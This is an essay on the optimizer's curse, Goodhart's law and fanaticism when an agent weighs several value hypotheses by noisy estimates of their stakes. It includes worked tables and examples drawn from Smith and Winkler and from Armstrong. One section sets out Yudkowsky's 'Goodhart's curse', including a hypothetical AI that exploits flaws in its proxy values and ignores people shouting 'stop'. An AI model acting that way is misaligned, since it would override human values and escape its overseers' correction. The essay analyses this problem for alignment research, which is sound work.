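# Overestimated stakes and the optimizer's curse across value hypotheses

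## Value hypotheses, stakes and the optimizer's curse

An agent that is unsure what is valuable can treat each candidate account of value as a hypothesis, give it a probability, and take the action with the highest probability-weighted total value. Philosophers developed this rule for people torn between moral theories, and AI researchers have since adopted it for machines that have to act while people disagree about ethics. The agent also needs to know how much is at stake if a given hypothesis is right, which it can usually only estimate. Choosing by estimates leads to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even when every individual estimate is unbiased. When the estimates are of stakes, the same effect can determine which account of value the agent acts on.

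### Value hypotheses and the mixture

Take an agent with several value hypotheses, $i = 1, 2, \dots$. Each one is a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome) with a probability $p_i$ of being right, and the probabilities sum to 1. The utility function splits into two parts. The first, $v_i(a)$, scores each available action $a$ on hypothesis $i$, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The second, $s_i$, is the stakes: the size of the difference between the best and the worst available outcome, in a unit that all the hypotheses share. Setting the worst action at 0 costs nothing, because adding a constant to a utility function changes no choice. Action $a$ then has utility $s_i v_i(a)$ on hypothesis $i$, and the agent picks the action that maximizes the mixture:

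$$M(a) = \sum_i p_i \, s_i \, v_i(a)$$

A hypothesis enters this sum with weight $p_i s_i$, so an unlikely hypothesis can outweigh a likely one. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, gives the example of a driver at a blind corner. Speeding round it will probably do no harm. The reason to slow down is the small chance of running someone over and how bad that would be. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that the road is clear, in which case speeding gains 1 unit of convenience, and a 0.01 probability that someone is crossing, in which case speeding loses 1,000 units. The likely hypothesis contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of speeding, and the unlikely one contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 in favour of slowing down, so the driver should slow down.

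The driver is unsure about a fact, but the arithmetic is the same for someone who is unsure about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a person with 49% credence (degree of belief) that the members of some animal species have moral standing. This person could give a human a very slight benefit by doing massive harm to the animals. Someone who followed the more probable theory would go ahead. Under the mixture, the person should refrain if the stakes on the minority hypothesis are more than 51/49 times the stakes on the other, or about 4% larger. Philosophers call the mixture rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

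Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied the same sum to an artificial agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They noted that ordinary methods suffice if the reward for each step is the credence-weighted sum of its choiceworthiness on every moral theory. They also warned that if one theory's numbers are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second set is a million times too large and the second theory gets undue weight. The theories therefore need a common scale, and philosophers dispute whether there is any fact about what that scale is for theories as unlike as utilitarianism (maximize total well-being) and deontology (keep to certain rules).

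Even on a shared scale, stakes can differ a lot. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, suggest that torture may count ten times as heavily against an act on a deontological theory as on a consequentialist one, which judges acts by their results. Their running example shows how an agent can misjudge stakes. A small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. One room holds an unconscious patient and another holds scarce insulin, and the robot can deal with only one fire. With little time or computing power, it predicts that the blockade will last, calculates that the insulin will save more people, and leaves the patient. A longer analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. The robot overestimated what utilitarianism had at stake in the insulin room by enough to reverse the utilitarian ranking of the two rooms. Szabo and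 Modgil respond by cutting the credence in utilitarianism for that one action, because the calculation behind it is unreliable.

An agent in the robot's position does not know $s_i$, so it puts a stakes estimate $\hat{s}_i$ into the mixture instead. The optimizer's curse is a general result from decision analysis about ranking options by estimates that contain errors.

### Why the top estimate disappoints

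*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker with $n$ options whose true values are $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$. An option's true value is the expected value that an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would calculate. The decision maker has only estimates $\hat{\mu}_1, \dots, \hat{\mu}_n$ from a cheaper analysis, perhaps a 50,000-dollar consulting study when a full analysis would cost millions. Suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average zero if the study were repeated many times with the true values fixed. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler proved that the chosen option's true value is, on average, lower than its estimate, unless the highest estimate always belongs to the best option.

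The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out cleanly. Let $k$ be the option that the decision maker picks and $m$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat{\mu}_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; \hat{\mu}_k - \mu_m \;\ge\; \hat{\mu}_m - \mu_m$$

The first inequality holds because $\mu_m$ is at least as large as $\mu_k$. The second holds because $\hat{\mu}_k$ is at least as large as $\hat{\mu}_m$, or the decision maker would have picked $m$. The right-hand side averages to zero over the errors because the estimate for $m$ is unbiased, so the left-hand side averages to zero or more. A tutorial, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), adds that the average is exactly zero only if the decision maker always picks the best option. The argument requires only that the estimates are unbiased, whatever the shape of the errors and whether or not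 they are independent of one another.

Unbiased estimates can mislead in a predictable direction. Each estimate is right on average over all the studies someone might run. But the decision maker acts on it only when it is higher than the others, and in those cases its error is more often positive.

The decision maker's disappointment is $\hat{\mu}_k - \mu_k$, the difference between the estimated and true value of the option they chose. This differs from their loss, $\mu_m - \mu_k$, which is how much more the best available option was truly worth than the chosen one.

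Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reprints, produces disappointment but no loss. Three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The option with the highest estimate looks better than it is seven times in eight, because all three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85 (exactly, $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$), which is also the expected disappointment because the option is worth zero. If the errors were twice as large, the expected disappointment would be too. The loss is zero because no other choice would have been better.

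Expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. With the same assumptions, Smith and Winkler found an expected disappointment of 0.56 for two options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Errors that the options share reduce the disappointment. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is too high or too low by an amount $d$ with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's error averages $0.75d - 0.25d = d/2$. If the errors always move together, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its error averages zero. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil field, where rival development plans may all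 rely on one estimate of how much oil is in the ground. A mistake in that estimate moves the estimated values of all the plans up or down together.

Identical options are the worst case for disappointment. To see how fast the effect fades, Smith and Winkler spread the three true values out to $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$ and kept the standard deviation of the errors at 1. The disappointment figures that they printed in 2006 came from a faulty simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. A selection:

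| Gap Δ | Expected disappointment, 2006 (wrong) | Expected disappointment, 2007 correction | Probability of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The old figures still circulate (Ben-Haim's 2019 notes reproduce them), and they greatly understate the curse. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the original figure. When they differ by two standard deviations, it is 0.21, four times the original.

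The last column also gives a lower bound on the loss. At a gap of 1, the decision maker picks a wrong option 27 times in 100 and loses at least 1 each time, so the average loss is at least 0.27. So unlike disappointment, the loss starts at zero when the options are identical, grows as mistakes lead to larger losses, and shrinks again once mistakes become rare.

*The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the optimizer may be choosing as well as anyone could. The mistake is to treat the winning estimate as a forecast of what the choice will yield. This fits the examples so far, in which every estimate is equally noisy and picking the highest is sensible. Smith and Winkler's remedy also addresses the forecast. They rank options by Bayesian posterior means, which combine each estimate with prior expectations, and this removes the expected disappointment.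 When some estimates are much noisier than others, though, the choice itself can be badly wrong, and the literature on Goodhart's law has a good example.

### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, defined them more formally. The one that matters most for noisy estimates is the regressional Goodhart effect: if a measure equals the goal plus some error, then selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. (The other three are extremal, where the measure reaches values at which its old relation to the goal breaks down; causal, where someone intervenes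 on the measure in a way that does not move the goal; and adversarial, where another agent with different aims exploits the choice of measure.)

Garrabrant illustrates the regressional effect with height and basketball. Height helps, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. For a numerical example, suppose the measured value is the sum of the goal and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the measured value is 4, then by symmetry the expected goal and the expected error are both 2. Garrabrant counts the optimizer's curse as an instance of this effect. Another is the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest of several honest bids probably came from a bidder who overestimated the item's value.

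Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal where the measure is highest. But Garrabrant calls it by far the most benign of the four effects. If it is the only one at work, the option with the highest measure is still the best choice in expectation. This holds in the numerical case, where the expected goal value is always half the measured value and so rises with it.

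But the advice assumes that the noise is about the same for every option. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a choice where it isn't. Five actions are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. Five other actions are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased. With five draws, the largest error averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about 12 among the good actions and about 96 among the bad ones. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one roughly nine times in ten, each time losing 30 compared with a good action.

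Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law in AI. Suppose humans have true values V and try to convey them to a powerful AI, which ends up with a utility function U. Goodhart's curse is the tendency of an agent that optimizes U to find the places where U lies above V. The agent can do this without hostile intent, simply by looking for high values of U, because upward errors are one of the things that make U high. This happens even if U is an unbiased estimate of V, by the same reasoning as in Smith and Winkler's proof.

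Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable system searches more options and can find smaller flaws in U. With equal, normally distributed noise, this growth is slow, and going from three options to thirty only raises the disappointment from 0.85 to about 2 standard deviations. The worry is more serious if the errors are much larger in some regions than in others, as in the choice between ten actions. Yudkowsky suggests that these larger errors are likely in regions where the value learning worked poorly.

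Yudkowsky argues that the problem remains even if the AI treats U as an estimate and keeps improving it. He distinguishes the formal target T, which the programmers told the AI to aim at, from U, the AI's current estimate of T. Learning brings U closer to T but does not correct the places where T differs from V. Suppose the programmers define human values by reference to human brains. A young AI that knows little about brains will take people's protests as evidence about T. A more advanced AI scans a brain and works out that, under the definition as written, the best outcome is to feed everyone heroin. It is then no longer uncertain about T, so it learns nothing new from people shouting "stop".

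The entry also discusses an agent much like the one with several value hypotheses. This agent holds a probability distribution over utility functions and avoids actions that might be bad under some of them. Yudkowsky doubts that this is enough protection, because a wide search will tend to find actions for which the agent has underestimated its uncertainty.

Yudkowsky concedes that the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and credits Garrabrant with a case in which it does little harm. If two quantities are positively correlated and jointly normal, then picking the highest value of one will probably also give a very high value of the other. The harm therefore depends a lot on how the errors are distributed across the options. In the mixture, an error in $\hat{s}_i$ raises or lowers the estimated values of all the actions that score well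 on hypothesis $i$ together.

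## How errors in stakes decide which hypothesis the agent serves

An error in $\hat{s}_i$ scales the estimated value of every action that serves hypothesis $i$ by the same factor, so the optimizer's curse here comes from selecting among hypotheses and depends little on the number of actions. An agent that compares a thousand ways of serving one hypothesis multiplies the value of each by the same stakes estimate, so the extra search neither exposes the error nor averages it out. The curse gets worse with more hypotheses or noisier estimates of their stakes.

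### Selecting on probability times stakes

The effect is easiest to see when the hypotheses compete for a single resource, such as a budget, and returns are linear, meaning that each extra dollar achieves as much as the last. Let $x_i$ be the share of the budget that goes to hypothesis $i$, so that the shares sum to 1 and $v_i = x_i$. The agent then maximizes

$$\hat{M}(x) = \sum_i p_i \, \hat{s}_i \, x_i$$

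This is a weighted average of the products $p_i \hat{s}_i$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The agent therefore gives the entire budget to the hypothesis with the largest product, even if another product is nearly as large.

It is convenient to measure errors in stakes as factors, using the decade (a factor of ten) as the unit. Write $\hat{s}_i = s_i \times 10^{e_i}$, where $e_i$ is the error in decades. Taking logarithms gives

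$$\log_{10}(p_i \hat{s}_i) = \log_{10}(p_i s_i) + e_i$$

The agent picks the hypothesis with the largest left-hand side, which is the regressional Goodhart effect on a logarithmic scale. Here, an "error of one decade" means that $e_i$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of such estimates fall between one-tenth and ten times the true stakes.

Suppose that all the hypotheses have equal probabilities and equal true stakes, and that their errors are independent. The true parts are then identical, and the agent simply serves the hypothesis with the largest error. The figures for equally good options carry over with decades as the unit. Among three hypotheses the largest error averages 0.85 standard deviations, and $10^{0.85}$ is about 7, so the agent typically overestimates the stakes of the hypothesis it serves about sevenfold. ("Typically" here refers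 to the geometric mean, the average taken on the logarithmic scale.) The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Number of hypotheses | Errors of 0.3 decades | Errors of 1 decade | Errors of 2 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8-fold | 7-fold | 49-fold |
| 10 | 2.9-fold | 35-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 30 | 4.1-fold | 110-fold | 12,000-fold |

The largest error grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, but when a standard deviation is a factor of ten, the typical largest overestimate still rises from 7-fold among three to 110-fold among thirty.

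### Why stakes are more exposed than probabilities

Only the product of probability and stakes matters in the mixture, but stakes are easier to get wrong by a large factor. Credences, as Ecoffet and Lehman note, are probabilities and therefore sum to one across the theories. An agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.6 when the right figure is 0.5 overestimates it only 1.2-fold, and no probability can exceed 1. The agent also has to take the extra probability from other hypotheses, which gives it a chance to notice the mistake. Stakes have no maximum and no fixed total, so the agent can raise them for one hypothesis without changing any others.

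For example, suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and all have stakes of 10. For the third to overtake the first through a change in probability alone, the agent would have to raise its probability from 5% to about 39% and cut the other two in proportion. For it to do so through a change in stakes alone, the agent would have to set its stakes at 121 instead of 10.

This protection disappears for very small probabilities. If a hypothesis deserves a probability of one in a million and the agent gives it one in ten thousand, the other probabilities barely have to change for the total to remain one. The product $p_i \hat{s}_i$ is then 100 times too large, as if the agent had overestimated the stakes a hundredfold. The important distinction is therefore whether a quantity can be off by a large factor, as tiny probabilities and nearly all stakes can.

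### One speculative hypothesis against two familiar ones

Suppose an agent has one budget and three value hypotheses, A, B and C. A and B are familiar accounts of value, and the agent knows their stakes to within a factor of about two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. C is speculative, and the agent's estimate of its stakes is typically off by a factor of 100, or 2 orders of magnitude.

| Hypothesis | Probability $p$ | Stakes estimate $\hat{s}$ | Error (decades) | $p\hat{s}$ | $ps$ if all true stakes are 10 |
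|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0.35 | 15 | 0.3 | 5.25 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 10,000 | 2 | 500 | 0.5 |

On these estimates the agent devotes everything to C, and it should if the estimates are right. A 5% chance of gaining 10,000 is worth far more than a 60% chance of gaining 10, for the same reason that the driver should slow down at the blind corner.

Suppose the true stakes are 10 for all three. A is then the best hypothesis to serve, and C is the worst by a wide margin. An estimate of 10,000 for C would be 3 decades too high, or 1.5 standard deviations of C's error, and an upward error at least that large occurs about one time in 15. But C overtakes A if the agent overestimates C's stakes by only a little more than a factor of 12 (6 divided by 0.5). That is 1.08 decades, just over half a standard deviation, and it happens in about 29% of cases. Allowing for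 the errors in A and B lowers the figure to about 28%, because C then has to beat whichever of the two looks better.

Each time the agent serves C, it achieves a true value of 0.5, whereas serving A would have achieved 6. Overall, the agent serves A about 51% of the time, B about 21% and C about 28%, and the true value averages 3.9. If C's error had been 0.3 decades like the others, the agent would have served C well under 1% of the time and the average would have been about 5.3. Most of the loss therefore comes from C, even though the agent gives it only a 5% probability.

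The problem gets worse if that 5% is divided among more hypotheses. Say C is replaced with ten speculative hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.005, true stakes of 10 and an independent error of 2 decades. Each needs a 120-fold overestimate to beat A, which happens about 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the ten beats A is about 80%. An agent that keeps inventing unlikely accounts of value with poorly known stakes will almost certainly end up serving one of them, even if it is careful to give each a low probability.

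The 29% depends on what it means for the estimates to be right on average. In this example an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor, which is a natural reading of "to within a factor of 100". But a hundredfold overestimate adds 990 to a true figure of 10, while a hundredfold underestimate subtracts only 9.9. The ordinary average of such estimates is therefore too high, by a factor of about 40,000 when the errors are 2 decades. Smith and Winkler assumed estimates whose ordinary average is correct. If the agent scaled down all its estimates to make their ordinary averages correct, C would win only two or three times in a thousand. This adjustment changes no choice when all the estimates are equally noisy, because it multiplies them all by the same number, but it can change the choice when one is much noisier than the others. An agent therefore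 has to know which kind of estimate it has been given.

Diminishing returns soften the contest. Suppose that the value of a budget share grows with its logarithm, so that the agent maximizes $\sum_i p_i \hat{s}_i \ln x_i$. (The logarithm has no lowest value, so $\hat{s}_i$ is now a multiplier and no longer the gap between best and worst.) The agent then spends until the last dollar is equally productive everywhere, which means

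$$x_i = \frac{p_i \hat{s}_i}{\sum_j p_j \hat{s}_j}$$

With the estimates in the table, C gets 500/511.25, or about 98% of the budget, and A and B get about 1% each. With the true stakes, A would get 60%, B 35%, and C 5%. Every hypothesis now receives something, but the agent still spends almost everything on C.

Logarithmic returns reduce the effect of moderate errors, but they also remove the margin within which small errors have no effect. Under linear returns, the agent can overestimate C's stakes twofold without changing its allocation, but a 13-fold overestimate makes it spend the whole budget on C. Under logarithmic returns, the twofold overestimate raises C's share from 5% to 9.5%, and the 13-fold one raises it to about 41%.

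Philosophers call C's dominance here fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes it as being too sensitive to stakes and not sensitive enough to credences. The paper also considers ranking options by their median value, a rule under which a theory with more than half the credence decides every choice. Here the agent would serve A under that rule no matter how badly it misestimated C's stakes. But if C's stakes really were 10,000, ignoring them would lose 494 units. The agent cannot tell from the estimate alone whether it is being fanatical about real stakes or has made a large error.

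### Disappointment that costs nothing

The first table does not measure harm. If the hypotheses have equal probabilities, equal true stakes and equal noise, an agent that overestimates the stakes of its chosen hypothesis 35-fold will be greatly disappointed, but it loses nothing by its choice, because no other hypothesis would have been better.

People often confuse being disappointed with being worse off. The essay *Goodhart's curse and limitations on AI alignment* argues that most proposals for aligning AI with human values will fail under enough optimization pressure, partly because of the optimizer's curse. Several readers objected that the curse makes the optimizer disappointed without making it worse off than someone who optimized less. One of them described an AI that can predict which of two choices is better but not how good either is. This AI can't be disappointed because it forms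 no expectations, but it takes the same actions as an AI that does form them, and the reader saw no reason to prefer one to the other.

The objection is right about disappointment. It also shows why removing the forecast would not help in the running example, since a comparing AI that used the same noisy figures would still rank C above A. But the further claim that taking the top-ranked choice is always best in expectation is too strong. Another commenter in the same discussion said, more carefully, that the argument needed some assumptions about the errors, but was not sure which ones.

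The essay's reply is that errors compound over repeated choices, until the results may be worse than if the optimizer had never started. Independent errors need not compound this way. But an agent that has settled on an estimate of C's stakes may use it in every later decision. In that case, the 28% is the chance that the agent serves C repeatedly, and its errors don't cancel over further decisions.

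### What turns disappointment into loss

One way the agent loses value is by serving the wrong hypothesis when its errors reverse the order of two whose true products differ. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three options apply directly, since taking logarithms preserves the ranking. Suppose the true products of three hypotheses are tenfold apart and the typical error in each estimate is also tenfold. The agent then picks the best hypothesis 73% of the time. Each mistake loses at least 90% of the achievable value, because the second-best product is only a tenth of the best, so the average loss is at least 24%. If the true products are a hundredfold apart, the agent picks wrongly only 8% of the time, and the average loss is at least 8%. If they are 2.5-fold apart, it picks wrongly half the time, but a mistake may lose only 60%, so the average loss is at least 30%. The loss is therefore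 largest when the true differences are somewhat smaller than a typical error.

Even so, if its estimates are equally noisy and it has no other reason to prefer one hypothesis, an agent in this position is doing as well as its information allows. A simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, illustrates this with charities. An imaginary evaluator ranks 30 interventions whose true effects vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 50. In the median run, the evaluator overestimates the top intervention by about 50 lives. It identifies the true best in only a narrow majority of runs, but funding the top-ranked intervention is still the best policy.

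Noise does more harm when some estimates are noisier than others. titotal then made half of the interventions "speculative", with errors four times as large and true effects drawn from the same distribution as before. The evaluator chose a speculative intervention 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives. That ratio depends on speculative interventions being no better on average. If they were much better, ignoring them would be a mistake.

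Yudkowsky's choice between five good actions with small errors and five bad ones with large errors is a more severe case with the same structure. An agent that chose at random would average −5, while one that takes the highest estimate averages about −17. The agent would do better if all ten estimates had the larger errors, because a good action would then have the highest estimate more often than not.

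A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the curse with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine range from 36 to 60 and can be wrong by almost 20 coins either way. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine of the boxes with noisy labels hold 45 coins. Because 60 is the highest of nine noisy estimates, it is probably much too high, and someone who takes this into account will choose the box with the exact label.

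C is like the box marked 60, except that there is only one of it. One noisy hypothesis is enough to cause harm, because C's error is so much larger than the errors in A and B that roughly half of its possible estimates are far above the truth. Its low estimates don't make up for the high ones. If the agent thinks that C's stakes are 0.1 when they are 10, it serves A or B, which it should have done anyway.

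Errors that multiply every stakes estimate by the same factor cause no loss. If the agent overestimates all the stakes a hundredfold, the products in the running example become 600, 525 and 50,000, but their order stays the same, and so does the agent's choice. A commenter on *Goodhart's curse and limitations on AI alignment* made this point about an AI that is uniformly too optimistic. Under logarithmic returns, the common factor also cancels from the shares.

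Errors in stakes cancel only if they multiply the estimates for all the hypotheses by the same factor. Adding 100 to every stakes estimate instead adds $100p_i$ to each product, which favours the more probable hypotheses. Errors shared by only some hypotheses don't cancel either. If ten speculative hypotheses rely on the same inflated guess about the size of the future, and A and B don't, the error raises all ten relative to A and B. This can lead the agent to serve one of the ten instead of A or B, although it doesn't change which of the ten looks best.

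### When it is right to serve only one hypothesis

An agent that spends its whole budget on one account of value looks like a victim of Goodhart's law, even if we ignore errors in the stakes. Armstrong (2019) argued in *When Goodharting is optimal* that this appearance can be misleading. His example is a robot on a row of three squares that can move one square left or right, or stay put, on each turn. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for each turn the robot spends on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns the first a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, despite the tiny difference in probability.

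Armstrong defends this policy by arguing that someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed to it in advance. Before learning which reward function is more probable, that person has an even chance of getting every turn if the robot serves only the more probable function. If the robot divides its time, they get less than half the turns, because it wastes some crossing the middle. They will object once they know the probabilities, but the rule was still the best one available beforehand. Always serving the less probable function would have been just as good, and so would picking one at random.

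This argument treats each reward function as equally likely to win. Noisy stakes preserve that symmetry if every estimate is equally noisy, because each function then has the same chance of benefiting from a lucky error. With only two functions of equal true product, the symmetry holds even if the noise is unequal, because the difference between two independent symmetric errors is as likely to be positive as negative. With more than two, unequal noise can break the symmetry. Suppose that ten functions have equal true products, nine with errors of 0.3 decades and one with an error of 2 decades. The noisiest one wins about 41% of the time, although its fair share would be 10%. Someone who cared about one of the other nine could predict this and would prefer a lottery.

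Armstrong's defence also takes the robot's probabilities and rewards as settled, so it works only if the stakes are correct on average given the robot's estimates. Smith and Winkler attribute the optimizer's curse to the difference between this condition and unbiasedness. When C's true stakes are 10, the agent's estimates may well centre on 10, but this doesn't imply that when the agent's estimate is 10,000, the true stakes centre on 10,000. An agent that selects on its estimates needs the second property, which an unbiased procedure doesn't provide. Armstrong's argument holds if the agent uses stakes that it expects to be correct on average, given everything it knows about how noisy its estimates are. The standard way to obtain such figures is to combine the estimates with a prior.

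Armstrong states the underlying assumption in another post, *All I know is Goodhart*. An agent knows that its proxy differs from the true objective, but it considers each possible error exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors then cancel in expectation, so the agent maximizes the proxy as if it were the true objective. If the agent also knows that maximizing the proxy would leave the true objective worse off than some default policy would, the errors no longer cancel, and the agent will pursue something other than the bare proxy. A commenter doubted that this one restriction would achieve much, since the agent may find a different policy that exploits the proxy in a way the restriction doesn't cover. An agent with noisy stakes estimates is in a better position because it can know which of its estimates are noisy.

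Armstrong thinks people are often right to fear an agent that serves one hypothesis, even when the figures are accurate. He gives several conditions under which the robot's policy stops being a good model, and noisy estimates of the stakes affect each condition differently.

The agent has to maximize the mixture, which can differ from serving the most probable hypothesis. In the robot's case these coincide, because the two rewards exclude each other and are equally easy to collect. They differ in the running example, where A is the most probable hypothesis but maximizing the mixture serves C. Serving the most probable hypothesis would protect the agent against errors in stakes, but it would also discard all the information in the stakes.

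The correct hypothesis must also not get a systematically low probability. Armstrong worries that learning procedures favour simple reward functions, while the right one is probably complicated. It may then get a very low probability or be missing from the list. Noisy stakes compound the problem of low probability. If a correct hypothesis starts with a tenth of the probability it should have, its stakes must happen to be overestimated tenfold to make up the difference, and if it is missing, no stakes estimate can help.

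Some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others. Making human lives go well is hard, while increasing a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" may be easy. An agent that considers many functions will find some that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable, and it will put its efforts there. In the notation used here, an easy function has a large achievable gain $s_i$. Armstrong compares this problem with the winner's curse, but the comparison is loose because the agent has made no error. The easy function really does offer more reward per unit of effort. If the agent also has to estimate how much each function offers, it faces a true winner's curse as well, and favours both functions that are easy to satisfy and functions that only look easy. Armstrong's remedy is to put all the functions on an equal scale, which has its own drawbacks.

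Diminishing returns give the agent a reason to serve more than one hypothesis. Armstrong replaces the robot's constant reward with one that falls very slowly, so that after $n$ turns on a square the next turn there gives a reward of $1/(\ln n + 1)$. He also has the robot discount future rewards. As long as neither probability is zero, the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, but the visits to one can be far longer than the visits to the other. If the same returns apply to hypotheses A and C, with products of 6 and 500, and we ignore travel time and discounting, the agent first prefers a turn on A when C's reward has fallen to 6/500 of its starting value, so that $\ln n + 1 \approx 83$. By then it has spent more than $10^{35}$ turns on C. Returns that diminish this slowly give no practical protection against a large error in stakes, and even the logarithmic returns above,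 which diminish faster, left C with 98%.

Finally, a compromise may have a higher expected reward than serving one hypothesis alone. Armstrong adds two squares to the robot's world. One gives a reward of 0.7 under the left-hand reward function and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and the other does the reverse. The robot now goes to one of these squares, where it expects about 0.6 per turn, compared with 0.5 at either end. Armstrong concludes that such gains from compromise make Goodhart effects much less serious.

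Noisy stakes estimates can make the agent miss the compromise, even when the two reward functions are equally probable and equally important. The agent prefers the far left square to the compromise if it weights the left-hand function more than 1.67 times as heavily as the right-hand one, and the same holds in reverse for the far right square. If each stakes estimate has an independent error of only 0.3 decades, the agent chooses one of the far squares about 60% of the time, and it then loses a sixth of the value it could have had. With equal probabilities, equal true stakes and equal noise, mistakes about the stakes are therefore guaranteed to lose no value only when there is no better middle option to miss.

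A mistake does more damage when serving one hypothesis harms the other. Armstrong also considers squares that yield 1.5 on one reward function and −0.1 on the other. If A and C were related like this and their true products were 6 and 0.5, serving A would be worth $1.5 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 8.95$, while serving C by mistake would be worth $1.5 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0.15$.

Armstrong summarizes these interactions by the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that cannot do better on one reward function without doing worse on another. If the boundary is well rounded, small errors in the weights have small effects. If it is flat, as it is with linear returns and a single budget, a small error can move the outcome from one extreme to the other. The shape is a good guide to the effects of small errors, but an error of a factor of 1,000 will push the agent close to one end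 of almost any boundary.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in reply to Armstrong that the argument assumes an agent that cannot learn more about the true reward function. If it can, learning more first is almost always better than committing to its current best guess. The running example supports Shah's point. If the agent could learn before choosing that C's stakes are 10, but still had only its noisy estimates for A and B, the average value achieved would rise from 3.9 to about 5.3. But the agent can learn C's true stakes only if they exist and are on the same scale as A's and B's.

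## Whether a value hypothesis has a true scale to overestimate

An estimate can be too high only if there is a true figure for it to exceed. When the agent puts C's stakes at 10,000, the true figure would be the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes according to C, measured in a unit that also applies to A and B. C's preferences don't supply such a unit, so unless something else does, the agent's figure can't be an overestimate.

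### What preferences leave open

The usual way to measure the strength of a preference is with gambles. Suppose someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a coin flip between X and Z. Then Y lies halfway between the other two in value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function. But if $u$ describes the preferences, so does $ku + c$ for any positive $k$ and any constant $c$.

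The preferences on hypothesis $i$ therefore fix the scores $v_i$ in the mixture but not the stakes $s_i$. If the agent divides C's stakes by 1,000, every preference on C stays the same, but the product of probability and stakes falls from 500 to 0.5 and C drops from first place to last. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the name "arbitrary unit argument" for the sceptical argument that, if a moral theory is only a ranking of prospects, it is meaningless to call its unit of value larger or smaller than another theory's.

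A value hypothesis often does have a true scale that an agent can overestimate. This depends on whether the agent is unsure about facts, about values that share some common outcome, or about values that share nothing.

### Facts, pegs and values with no common measure

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik imagines someone with a single, settled utility function that measures pleasure by the number of neurons firing per second in certain parts of the brain. This person can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for one minute. They know that the human scores 1, but they have studied elephants less and think the pair is equally likely to score 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, so they are the better choice. A later measurement could show that 1.25 was too high, and the same is true of any stakes estimate based on purely factual uncertainty.

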